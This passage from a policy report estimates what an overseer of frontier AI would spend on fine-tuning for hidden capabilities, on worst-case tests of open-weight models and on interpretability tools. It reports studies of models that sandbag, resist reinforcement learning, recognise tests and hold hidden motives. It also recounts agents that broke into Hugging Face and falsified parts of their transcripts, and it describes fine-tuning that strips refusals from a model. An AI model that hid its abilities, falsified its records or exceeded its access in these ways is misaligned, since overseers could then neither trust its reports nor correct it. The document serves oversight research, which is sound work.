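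How much an overseer needs to spend depends on the results of small tests. In 2025, o1 scored 26.6% on three of PaperBench's papers, while the best attempts by people with doctoral training in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work. A model that can't do research with one chip is unlikely to do it well with ten thousand, so cheap tests gave some reassurance. They no longer do, because Opus 5.5 uses experiments more efficiently than the best expert on TasteVal. An overseer could pay for much larger tests, hoping to find that the skill doesn't carry over to larger experiments, but it would be far cheaper to assume that it does and require safeguards on that basis. A developer that disagreed could run the larger test on its own chips, and the overseer would only have to check the work.

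## Fine-tuning a model to find its full capability

In the tests described so far, evaluators use the model as the developer supplies it. Someone with the model's weights who wants to misuse it can train it further, and a little training sometimes brings out abilities that prompting had not revealed. Evaluators who want to know what the model could do after such training have to fine-tune it too.

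### Why prompting can understate ability

A model that refuses to answer scores zero, even if it could answer correctly. This happened when OpenAI tested gpt-oss, its open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), on written questions about biological threats. After further training stopped the refusals and improved the model's skills, it scored above the human experts' baseline.

A model may also have had little practice with a tool, such as a web browser, that would greatly improve its results. Or it may underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. The same effect can arise by accident, for instance when a developer tries to remove dangerous knowledge but only hides it.

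To correct for these problems, an evaluator goes through five steps:

1. Get access to the weights, or to a service that fine-tunes the model on customers' data.
2. Choose what to train on. Supervised fine-tuning needs demonstrations, meaning examples of the task done well. Reinforcement learning needs tasks and a way to score attempts at them.
3. Train the model, usually several times with different settings.
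4. Retest it on tasks that were not in the training data.
5. Compare the result with the original model, to see what prompting missed, and with other available models, to see what this one would add to a misuser's options.

### What the training costs

In supervised fine-tuning, each token costs the same 6N operations as in pretraining, where N is the number of active parameters. With D pretraining tokens:

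- operations ≈ 6N × examples × tokens per example × passes through the data
- share of pretraining ≈ examples × tokens per example × passes ÷ D

Reinforcement learning costs more per token because the model has to write the attempts before it can learn from them. Writing takes about 2N operations per token and the update takes 6N:

- operations ≈ 8N × attempts × tokens per attempt
- share of pretraining ≈ 4 × attempts × tokens per attempt ÷ 3D

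Some methods also run a frozen copy of the original model on every attempt, which *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) counts as another 2N. Grading the attempts adds compute too. The kind of grading that takes the least compute, a simple pass-or-fail reward, teaches the model little, according to *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026).

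If generating text takes ten times as much chip time per operation as training, as assumed earlier, the 2N operations for writing each token take as much chip time as 20N training operations. The total is then equivalent to 26N training operations per token, or 4.3 times the chip time for a pretraining token.

The table applies these formulas to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion pretraining tokens. Its pretraining would cost about $25 million, using Denain and Wu's conversion from operations to dollars at 25% utilisation and $2.25 per chip-hour. The last column assumes a larger model pretrained on the same number of tokens for $500 million. All the rows leave out grading, staff and failed runs.

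| Training | Tokens | Share of pretraining | Cost for DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Cost for the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised: 1,000 examples of 10,000 tokens, 10 passes | 100 million | 0.0003% | $75 | $1,500 |
| Reinforcement learning: 256,000 attempts of 512 tokens | 131 million | 0.002% | $420 | $8,600 |
| Reinforcement learning: 100,000 attempts of 100,000 tokens | 10 billion | 0.13% | $32,000 | $660,000 |
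| Reinforcement learning: 100,000 attempts of 1 million tokens | 100 billion | 1.3% | $320,000 | $6.6 million |
| Reinforcement learning: 1 million attempts of 1 million tokens | 1 trillion | 13% | $3.2 million | $66 million |

The short attempts in the second row are based on *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026), which trained models as large as DeepSeek-V3.1 on 256 attempts per step, each at most 512 tokens long. The 1,000 steps are an assumption.

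Supervised fine-tuning costs almost nothing by this count, but an evaluator can't rent a large cluster for two minutes. By a common rule of thumb, training all of a model's weights takes 16 bytes of memory per weight, so V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion would need about 26 terabytes, or 320 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Renting those for a working day costs about $5,800. The evaluator can use far fewer chips by freezing the original weights and training a small set of new ones, as the study of memorised data did.

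Retesting a model can easily cost more than fine-tuning it. The set of 500 agent tasks described earlier cost up to $343,000 at a budget of 50 million tokens per attempt, even with caching, and the evaluator needs results from before and after fine-tuning.

Long attempts make reinforcement learning expensive because the model learns so little from each one. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, even if the attempt took a million tokens. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes this problem. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies that data on scaling reinforcement learning are thin and that the methods have probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's first reasoning models. It agrees, however, that when a model can solve a task with more test-time compute, buying that compute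 is often cheaper than further reinforcement learning. An evaluator should therefore usually try a larger token budget first and save reinforcement learning for tasks the model never solves.

### Early evidence that a little training goes a long way

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques for improving a model after pretraining, including tools, prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning. To compare them, they estimated each technique's compute-equivalent gain:

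- compute-equivalent gain = training compute needed to reach the improved score without the technique ÷ training compute actually used

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. The fine-tuning they required typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. For example, teaching a model to answer questions with a web browser used about 0.01% and gave a gain of more than 13. Further training on a carefully cleaned set of scientific texts, one of the techniques that needed the most compute, used about 10%.

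Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and they warn that the individual estimates are uncertain. Most of the gains were specific to one kind of task, so a gain of 20 doesn't mean the model became as good overall as one trained with 20 times the compute. They counted only compute, not the work of developing the techniques.

Those techniques mostly added to what a model could do. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) studied how much training it takes to recover an ability that a model has but doesn't show. They trained models of about 7 billion parameters to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

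On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Training on one subject also tended to unlock others, even when each had its own password. But when the demonstrations came from a weaker model, performance often stayed well below the locked model's real ability. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens tests in which a developer trains a new model on an older model's answers.

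Reinforcement learning needed no demonstrations but far more data. In one method, the model wrote 640 solutions in each of 50 rounds, 32,000 in total, and trained on the best 64 from each round. This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding. It did much worse in mathematics, because the locked model imitated a model that almost never solved a problem, which left few correct solutions to reinforce.

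A model that someone has locked with a password is easy to unlock, perhaps easier than one that hides its abilities for its own reasons. In a small test with simplified models, those locked from the start of training took two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as those locked afterwards.

### Detecting models that underperform on purpose

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), researchers at AISI, Anthropic and the non-profit FAR.AI tested the same idea in a contest. One team prepared five models, two of which secretly underperformed on some tests, and a second team of three or four people had to find the two. The second team first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, and judged only one of the five models correctly. It then had 80 more hours in which it could also fine-tune the models,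 and judged two correctly.

Fine-tuning worked better than that score suggests. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of both underperforming models. The team missed one of them because that model underperformed only on tasks that involve tools, and the team had no time to set up training for those tasks. Taylor and colleagues ran that training after the contest, and the model's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

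The team also wrongly accused some honest models of hiding ability, partly because fine-tuning sometimes improved them too. One gained 10 points on science questions. This matters if an evaluator wants to know whether a model is hiding ability, but much less if the evaluator wants to know what a misuser could do with the model, since a misuser would benefit from the improvement whether the ability was hidden or new.

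The demonstration had to come from the task being tested, because training on other tasks did not improve the model that underperformed only on tool use. An overseer would therefore need a good demonstration for every dangerous task. If a model becomes better than any person at a task, nobody may be able to provide one, and the overseer would have to rely on reinforcement learning. That may also fail. In *Exploration Hacking* (2026), researchers built models to resist reinforcement learning, and the models did resist it.

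### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes a misuser who has strong technical skills, good software for reinforcement learning and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars, but who could not have trained such a model from scratch. The researchers used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system to train one version for biology, with a web browser, and another for hacking, with a code terminal. They also trained the model to stop refusing requests, which barely affected its other abilities.

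In biology, the fine-tuned model improved substantially. It did slightly better than o3, OpenAI's leading closed model, on one of OpenAI's own tests and worse on the rest. On average, it did about as well as o3 on four outside tests that SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run. Most of the improvement came from ending the refusals and adding the browser. A much cheaper effort might therefore have achieved most of the gain, although nobody could have known that in advance.

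Training the model on 264 practice hacking challenges produced no clear improvement. The model also failed in every simulated network unless it received hints. It had already had extensive reinforcement learning as an agent, and most of its failures were general, such as managing its time badly or stopping too early. Agents in 2026 are much better at long tasks, so extra hacking training might affect them differently.

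OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI requires stronger safeguards, in either area. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their scaffolds simple, so a better effort could have drawn out more capability. They also did not fine-tune the rival open models they used for comparison, so the results may overstate how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to those models.

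Few developers have followed this example. In August 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identified no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. It adds that the tests have no common standard, and that even simple fine-tuning can vary in algorithm, length and settings. In November, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) called for developers to treat worst-case fine-tuning tests as necessary before releasing open weights.

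A seven-figure budget is 0.2–2% of the cost of Grok 4's final training run, but 4–40% of the estimated $25 million cost of pretraining DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Testing is therefore most expensive relative to training for models that were cheap to train. Some of these models have open weights, and worst-case tests are most necessary for open-weight models.

### Reinforcement learning's share of training

If an overseer had to repeat the developer's post-training, the cost would depend on post-training's share of the final run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says that most language models once used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. That changed around September 2024, when researchers found ways to get gains from much more reinforcement learning.

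| Model or study | What the figure covers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | Post-training, as a share of all training chip-hours | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 2025 | Reinforcement learning, compared with pretraining | 3.75% |
| Experiments with small chess models, 2026 | Best share for reinforcement learning | 20–28% |
| Composer 2.5, 2026 | Further training and reinforcement learning, as a share of all compute | 85% |

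The first figure comes from *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which gives 5,000 chip-hours out of 2.788 million. The second comes from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). The other two figures appeared earlier in this report, and neither is for a leading American model. The chess models in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* had at most 680 million parameters, and the 85% in Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* includes further pretraining.

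Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pretraining, it would equal pretraining after eight months, so Epoch AI expected that pace to last little more than a year. Reinforcement learning has probably become a substantial part of many final runs, though its share could be anywhere from a tenth to more than half.

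If an overseer had to match all of a developer's post-training, the gap between evaluation and training costs would be much narrower than in 2024. For a $500 million final run, matching post-training would cost $5 million if post-training made up 1% of the run's cost, $125 million at 25% and $425 million at 85%. The overseer would have to pay this for each new model it tested.

An overseer rarely needs to repeat this work, though, because the finished weights already contain its results. The overseer only has to add whatever training a misuser might add. The hacking results for gpt-oss suggest that after a developer has done extensive reinforcement learning, a little more may change a model's general abilities only slightly. But the developer may have trained the model less in dangerous fields such as biology, so the overseer should concentrate its training there.

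The argument for matching the developer is stronger when the overseer tests an early version. If most of the reinforcement learning is still to come, the finished model may be far more capable than that version. Waiting and testing again would be cheaper than simulating the missing training, provided the developer doesn't use the model for important work in the meantime.

New training methods are harder to allow for. An evaluator who fine-tuned a model in early 2024 would probably have missed the gains possible with the reasoning methods that appeared that autumn. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let developers cut pretraining compute about tenfold for the same performance. They weren't necessarily expensive, since the 100,000 chip-hours used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero would cost about $225,000 at $2.25 an hour. The evaluator could have afforded that but didn't have the method. Davidson and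 colleagues suggest a safety buffer for this reason, so that protective measures start before a model reaches a level of ability considered dangerous. The buffer matters most for open weights, because a developer can't withdraw them when someone finds a better method.

### Which misuser to match

The amount of fine-tuning an overseer should do depends on who could get at the model and what they could spend.

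| How the model is available | Who could fine-tune it | What the overseer should try |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, with no fine-tuning service | The developer, or someone who steals the weights | Enough training to overcome refusals and deliberate underperformance |
| Closed, with a fine-tuning service | Any customer, within the service's limits | The same service, with a well-funded customer's budget |
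| Open weights | Anyone with the chips and skills | The budget of the best-funded plausible misuser |

Fine-tuning services belong in this comparison because they can be used to remove a closed model's safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites researchers who did this to GPT-3.5 Turbo. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) predicts that many users will lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards from open-weight models, and describes a few highly motivated people as the greater concern.

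For those few, a budget of $1 million to $10 million seems a sensible upper limit. That is 4 to 44 times the cost of the reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A criminal group would struggle to spend that much well, since it would also need expert engineers and good training data. A government could spend far more, but one that can afford reinforcement learning at a frontier developer's scale can probably build or obtain a capable model anyway. Testing at that scale would therefore reveal less about the danger of this particular release.

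Cursor's example shows that an outsider can go well beyond such a budget in relative terms. If the remaining 15% of Composer 2.5's compute was the original pretraining, Cursor used 5.7 times as much compute for further training. Cursor is a large software company with a commercial reason to do this, so its example is a poor guide to what a terrorist group would do but a reasonable one for a hostile state.

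An overseer may be able to pay for only the start of a training run and extrapolate to estimate what a richer misuser could achieve. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* finds that performance rises along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling, and that curves fitted to the early part of training closely matched the final results. The prediction holds only for a fixed model, method and set of tasks, and other methods can have higher ceilings. It also requires some early successes, so it won't work for a model that can't yet do the task.

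### Access and engineers

Many overseers could afford the computing in most of these examples but couldn't do the training, because it requires either the model's weights, which developers of closed models guard closely, or a fine-tuning service that allows the necessary training. A service built for ordinary customers may reject dangerous data, or offer supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning with tools.

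They also need engineers who can train very large models. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes some of the work involved in training Kimi K2.5, an open model with 1.04 trillion parameters. Cursor used one group of machines to generate attempts and another to update the model, and sent new weights to the first group while attempts were still running. It also had to build realistic environments for the agent to work in and adjust standard algorithms to keep training stable.

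Smaller projects also have difficulty with fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues struggled to get PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to work on their 7-billion-parameter models. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, says that the model's developers ran each stage of post-training several times because existing theory is too limited to predict the best settings. An evaluator who gets poor results from one run can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or the settings were wrong.

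The developer already has the weights, the chips and the engineers, so the overseer could require it to fine-tune the model under supervision. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss came close to this. SecureBio helped test a model that OpenAI had trained, but OpenAI decided how to train it. An overseer could go further by choosing the fields, setting the minimum budget, keeping the final test tasks secret and inspecting the training records.

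The main weakness is that the developer benefits from a poor result. A team that chooses bad settings or stops while scores are still rising makes the model look safer, even if it doesn't mean to deceive anyone. The overseer could test the team's skill by giving it a password-locked model, like those of Greenblatt and colleagues, and seeing whether the team's methods recover an ability that only the overseer knows how to unlock. For a few tasks, the overseer could also run its own small fine-tuning experiments inside the developer's data centre. If it got higher scores from the model than the developer had, it would have grounds to reject the developer's results and order the work redone.

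## The cost of interpretability research

Interpretability research examines what happens inside a model, whereas fine-tuning and test runs show what it does in the situations a tester tries. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Google's Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model, has 42 layers that each produce about 3,500 activations per token. Researchers may be able to use these activations to tell why a model did something, or whether it recognised a test without mentioning it in its output.

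The computing for the cheapest interpretability method costs less than $100, even for a model like Grok 4, while the most ambitious method could cost more than training the model did.

### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that looks for one property in the activations. To build one, a researcher:

1. collects examples with known labels, such as transcripts in which a model cheated and transcripts in which it didn't
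2. runs the model over them and records the activations at one layer
3. gives each number in the activation a weight, chosen so that the weighted sum is high for cheating and low otherwise
4. checks the result on examples that played no part in choosing the weights.

Step 2 takes nearly all the computation. Ten thousand examples of 1,000 tokens make 10 million tokens, and by the earlier formula, T/(3D), processing them takes one six-millionth of the computation for pretraining on 20 trillion tokens. For a $500 million run, that is about $80. Using the finished probe costs almost nothing if the model is running anyway, so an operator can leave it on all the time. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes of this kind that detect, in real time, when a model is getting a high score by exploiting the grading instead of doing the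 task.

Examples for training a probe are harder to get than chips. An overseer needs cases where it already knows what the model was doing, and none exist for a danger that nobody has seen yet. The overseer can stage some, but the probe may then learn to recognise the staging instead of the danger.

Some slightly more expensive tools don't need labels. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe one that reads out the concepts a layer represents, using an average of how the layer's activations influence the model's later output. Once fitted, the tool is a single table of numbers for each layer. They present the work as preliminary.

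### Translating activations into text

Anthropic published a more expensive method in May 2026. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train a copy of a model to describe the model's own activations in ordinary language. Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so they use a second copy to check the first:

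1. The original model reads some text, and the researchers record an activation at one layer.
2. The first copy, the verbaliser, turns that activation into a few short passages of text.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, sees only the passages and tries to recreate the activation.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser when the recreated activation is close to the original, while ordinary training improves the reconstructor.

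Both copies first need fine-tuning, because without it the verbaliser produces nonsense. For the fine-tuning, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be processing at the end of each.

For Gemma-3-27B, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, the reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours, which would cost $1,440 at $2.50 an hour. If Google pretrained the model on 14 trillion tokens at 25% utilisation, the reinforcement learning took about 0.02% as much chip time as pretraining. The same share of a $500 million run would be about $110,000. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that training such a tool may be prohibitively expensive at frontier scale, but Anthropic has done it for Claude Opus 4.6. On these figures, the cost appears small for anyone who can afford to train the model.

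Reading activations with the tool gets expensive because the verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each one. Explaining a transcript of 10,000 tokens, roughly the most that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider practical to read in full, takes 5 million tokens, or $200 at Claude Fable 5.2's output price. In a 50-million-token agent attempt, the model might write 500,000 tokens itself. Explaining just those would cost $10,000, about 150 times as much as the attempt, so an overseer would have to choose which moments to examine.

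The results affect whether test scores are meaningful. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that explanations showed signs of the model recognising a test on 26% of problems in the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, against less than 1% of real conversations. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the figure was 16%, although Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. These percentages depend on how many tokens the researchers sample, so they are useful for comparing tests but don't measure how strongly the model represents being tested.

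Anthropic also ran a contest in which an AI auditor had to find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a small Claude model. Without seeing the training data, the auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time with the text tool, compared with less than 3% with other tools. That is an improvement, but an auditor that misses a planted motive in at least 85% of attempts can't certify that a model has none.

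### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers would like to read a model's concepts from its individual numbers, but one number often responds to several unrelated things. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that a layer represents more concepts than it has numbers, so each concept is a pattern spread across many of them. A sparse autoencoder tries to find these patterns:

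1. The researchers run the model over billions of tokens of text and record the activations.
2. An encoder converts each activation into a much longer list, with one entry for each pattern, or feature, in the dictionary. Most entries must be zero.
3. A decoder adds up the features that are not zero to rebuild the original activation.
4. Training adjusts both parts to make the rebuilt activation accurate while using few features.
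5. People or another model look at the texts that activate each feature and give it a name.

A feature might represent a particular city or errors in code. Unlike with a probe, researchers don't have to decide in advance what to look for. But the dictionary has to cover everything the layer represents, and the vast majority of its features have nothing to do with safety.

### Deriving the cost

Suppose a model has L layers of width w and is dense, meaning that it uses all its parameters for every token. A standard layer has about 12w² parameters, so the model has about 12Lw². Give each layer one autoencoder with e times as many features as the layer's width, and train it on T tokens:

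- features per autoencoder = e × w
- parameters per autoencoder ≈ 2ew² (ew² in the encoder and ew² in the decoder)
- training all L autoencoders ≈ 6 × 2eLw² × T = 12eLw²T operations
- pretraining the model ≈ 6 × 12Lw² × D = 72Lw²D operations
- share of pretraining ≈ 12eLw²T ÷ 72Lw²D = eT/(6D)

The calculation assumes that training updates the whole autoencoder at every token, although most features are inactive and special software can skip some of the work. It leaves out the compute for running the model to record the activations, which would add T/(3D). For a model that activates only some of its parameters, the calculation becomes the autoencoders' parameters divided by the model's active parameters, multiplied by T/D.

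In a small case, e = 32 and the autoencoders are trained on a thousandth as much text as the model. The share is then 32/6,000, or about 0.5%, and recording the activations adds 0.03%. The table keeps T/D at 1/1,000 and shows how quickly the share grows with wider dictionaries, dictionaries at several places in each layer, and several versions of each dictionary. Researchers make several versions because they don't know in advance how many features should be active at once.

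| Features per unit of width (e) | Places per layer | Versions | Share of pretraining | Cost for a $500 million run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1 | 1 | 0.5% | $2.7 million |
| 32 | 3 | 1 | 1.6% | $8 million |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1 | 50% | $250 million |
| 1,000 | 3 | 5 | 250% | $1.25 billion |

### Checking the formula against Gemma Scope

The best public record of what interpretability research costs is Google DeepMind's set of autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained more than 2,000 autoencoders, covering three places in every layer of the two smaller models and a few layers of the largest. They used over 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3, or just over 6 × 10²² operations. That would cost about $160,000 at 25% utilisation and $2.25 per chip-hour.

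Counting parameters and tokens for every dictionary that Lieberum and colleagues list, with five versions of each, gives about 6 × 10²² operations, so the counting method works well. The short formula is less accurate. The main dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B have 131,000 features, which makes e about 37, and were trained on 8 billion tokens. If pretraining took 8 trillion tokens, the formula gives 0.6% of pretraining compute for one place per layer and 9% for three places with five versions. A direct count for the latter gives about 6%, which is lower because Gemma 2 9B has more parameters than 12Lw² implies.

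Storage was a large part of the project. Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 pebibytes (22,500 terabytes) of activations. They calculate that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days is at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once, but this depends on having cheap disks. At an assumed rental price of $20 per terabyte a month, an overseer would pay about $280,000 a month to store Gemma 2 9B's activations alone. Regenerating them separately for each of the 126 places would cost about $46,000. For a frontier model with 100 layers of width 16,000, the activations from one place per layer over 20 billion tokens would fill 128,000 terabytes. Storing them for a month would cost about as much as the autoencoder training in the table's first row.

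Researchers also have to label the features, and the main Gemma Scope dictionaries contain more than 30 million of them. If a cheap model uses 5,000 tokens per feature, at $1 per million tokens, the labels cost about $150,000, nearly as much as training the autoencoders.

The successor covers the Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) says making the successor involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than 1 trillion parameters. Training those parameters on 8 billion tokens each would take at least 5 × 10²² operations.

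McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, also trained tools that follow features from one layer to the next, which researchers need to trace a chain of reasoning. With the simplest method, the computation for such a tool grows with the square of the number of layers, because each layer's features connect to every later layer. McDougall and colleagues skipped inactive features, so the computation grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers. Even so, they built one type of tool across all layers only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For the larger models, they linked four chosen layers.

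### Why a complete dictionary could cost more than training

In 2024 Anthropic said that finding a complete set of features in one of its models, with the methods it had then, would take far more computing than training the model had. The formula shows how that can happen. Each rare concept needs its own feature, so a complete dictionary must be very wide. It also takes more text to train, because rare concepts must appear often enough for the autoencoder to learn them. If e and T grow by the same factor, the computing required grows by the square of that factor. In the small case, making both 14 times larger raises the computing from 0.5% of that used for pretraining to about 100%, and making both 50 times larger raises it to about 13 times that used for pretraining.

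Interpretability is the one kind of evaluation that might require more than the developer's training budget. But it is doubtful that spending that much would fully explain the model. Lieberum and colleagues point out that a wider dictionary of features sometimes just splits an old feature into narrower ones, and that researchers have no agreed measure of a dictionary's quality. In Anthropic's auditing contest, autoencoders trained on general text did not reliably help the auditor. They had features for the model's odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the motive that connected them. A larger dictionary might have contained one, but an overseer couldn't have known how large it needed to be.

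### The move away from full explanation

The developers' own teams have stopped making complete explanation their main goal. Google DeepMind's team now chooses problems by whether solving them would directly help with safety, a change it described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025. Later that month, it said in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders.

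Anthropic's team followed a year later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team used to work mainly towards a full understanding of a model's mechanisms and now concentrates on research that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading what models write is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that Anthropic increasingly has to investigate misbehaviour by its own models.

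Tools that turn activations into text are proving more practical than a full account of a model's mechanisms, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

This change lowers an overseer's costs. If developers no longer think fully explaining a model is the best use of their chips, an overseer has little reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on it. But the cheaper tools only provide clues that need checking by other means, so they can't replace the behavioural tests.

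### What an overseer would need

An overseer can reuse published tools almost for free. Google DeepMind's autoencoders are available under a licence that permits any use with credit, and *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* uses them to study a question their makers had left open. Anthropic has released its code and several trained text tools. But these releases are for open-weight models, and an autoencoder for Gemma can't decode Claude or GPT. The releases are mainly useful to an overseer for training staff and trying out methods before it gains access to a closed model.

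For a closed model, the overseer has to use the developer's tools or make its own. A hundred probes, text tools at five layers and one narrow autoencoder per layer would cost about $3.3 million in computing for a model like Grok 4, or 0.7% of the cost of its final training run. Without the autoencoders, the total falls to about $570,000. The overseer may not have to pay this for every release. Lieberum and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on a base model worked nearly as well on Google's chatbot version of it, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw text tools made for one version of Claude work on another, though they did not study this carefully. One set of tools might therefore work for all the products from the same pretraining run, with checks that it still works.

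The harder requirement is access to the weights, or at least to a system inside the developer's data centre that records activations. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, and that METR found agents had successfully falsified small parts of roughly 7% of those it evaluated. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

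With the weights, investigators could have rerun the model on the transcripts and recovered its activations for very little money. But if an agent had altered a transcript, the activations recovered from it would have been wrong too. An overseer should therefore require developers to keep the weights of any model involved in a serious incident, and to record some activations while agents are working.

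Companies may grant some of this access voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place independent evaluators inside the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. A law would still be useful, since a company can withdraw voluntary access when the findings become awkward.

Running its own research programme would cost an overseer much more than running existing tools, because it would have to fund failed ideas as well as successful ones. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is attempting such a programme. In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) proposes training a model on many experiments on another model, so that it can answer questions such as when the other model underperforms on purpose. An overseer could fund several such groups without employing all the specialists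 itself, but it would have to watch who else funds them. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or a partnership.

### Whether a developer's tools can provide independent evidence

A developer that supplies both the model and the tool for inspecting it could make the model look safer than it is. It could choose training data for the tool that leaves out the worrying cases, or train the model until the tool stops flagging problems. An honest developer could also mislead an overseer by accident. In Anthropic's contest, a text tool trained on a layer just before the middle of the model revealed the hidden motive, while tools trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through revealed only some of the habits that motive caused.

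A good training score does not show that an interpretability tool is accurate. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, by starting the tool's training with entirely implausible statements about what the model was processing. The finished tool rebuilt activations nearly as accurately as an ordinary one, yet 99.3% of its statements were implausible. A developer could therefore hand over a tool that has an excellent score but gives mostly false explanations.

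An overseer with access to the weights can test interpretability tools, so the objection holds only for tools it has to take on trust. The overseer could fine-tune copies of the model to have hidden motives that the developer doesn't know about, and count how many of those motives the tool finds. It could also change an activation in the way an explanation suggests and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a rhyme in which the tool indicated that Claude was planning to end a line with "rabbit". When they replaced rabbits with mice in the explanation and altered the activation accordingly, the line ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

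The overseer could also retrain the tool from the developer's code, using its own data and choice of layers, for about $110,000 per layer by the earlier estimate. Building its own probes would cost even less. If the developer's tool and the overseer's probes give different results for a transcript, the overseer knows to examine it further.

Even an untested tool provides some evidence when it finds a problem, because the developer has no motive to invent one. When it finds nothing, the overseer should give the result little weight until the tool has passed tests like these.

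## Building tests and the people they need

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a simulated company network for testing whether AI models can hack. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168 each. At that price, 12 runs cost about $2,000, far less than five months of work by security specialists. For tests like this one, most of the money goes on people rather than computing, because people have to design the tasks, measure how well humans do on them and work out what the results mean.

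### How Zero Energy works

AISI built the Zero Energy network with the US security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design, according to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The designers of AISI's earlier simulated networks planted a weak route for the model to find. Zero Energy has no planted route and is meant to test whether a model can find a way in by itself when experts have tried to leave none, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

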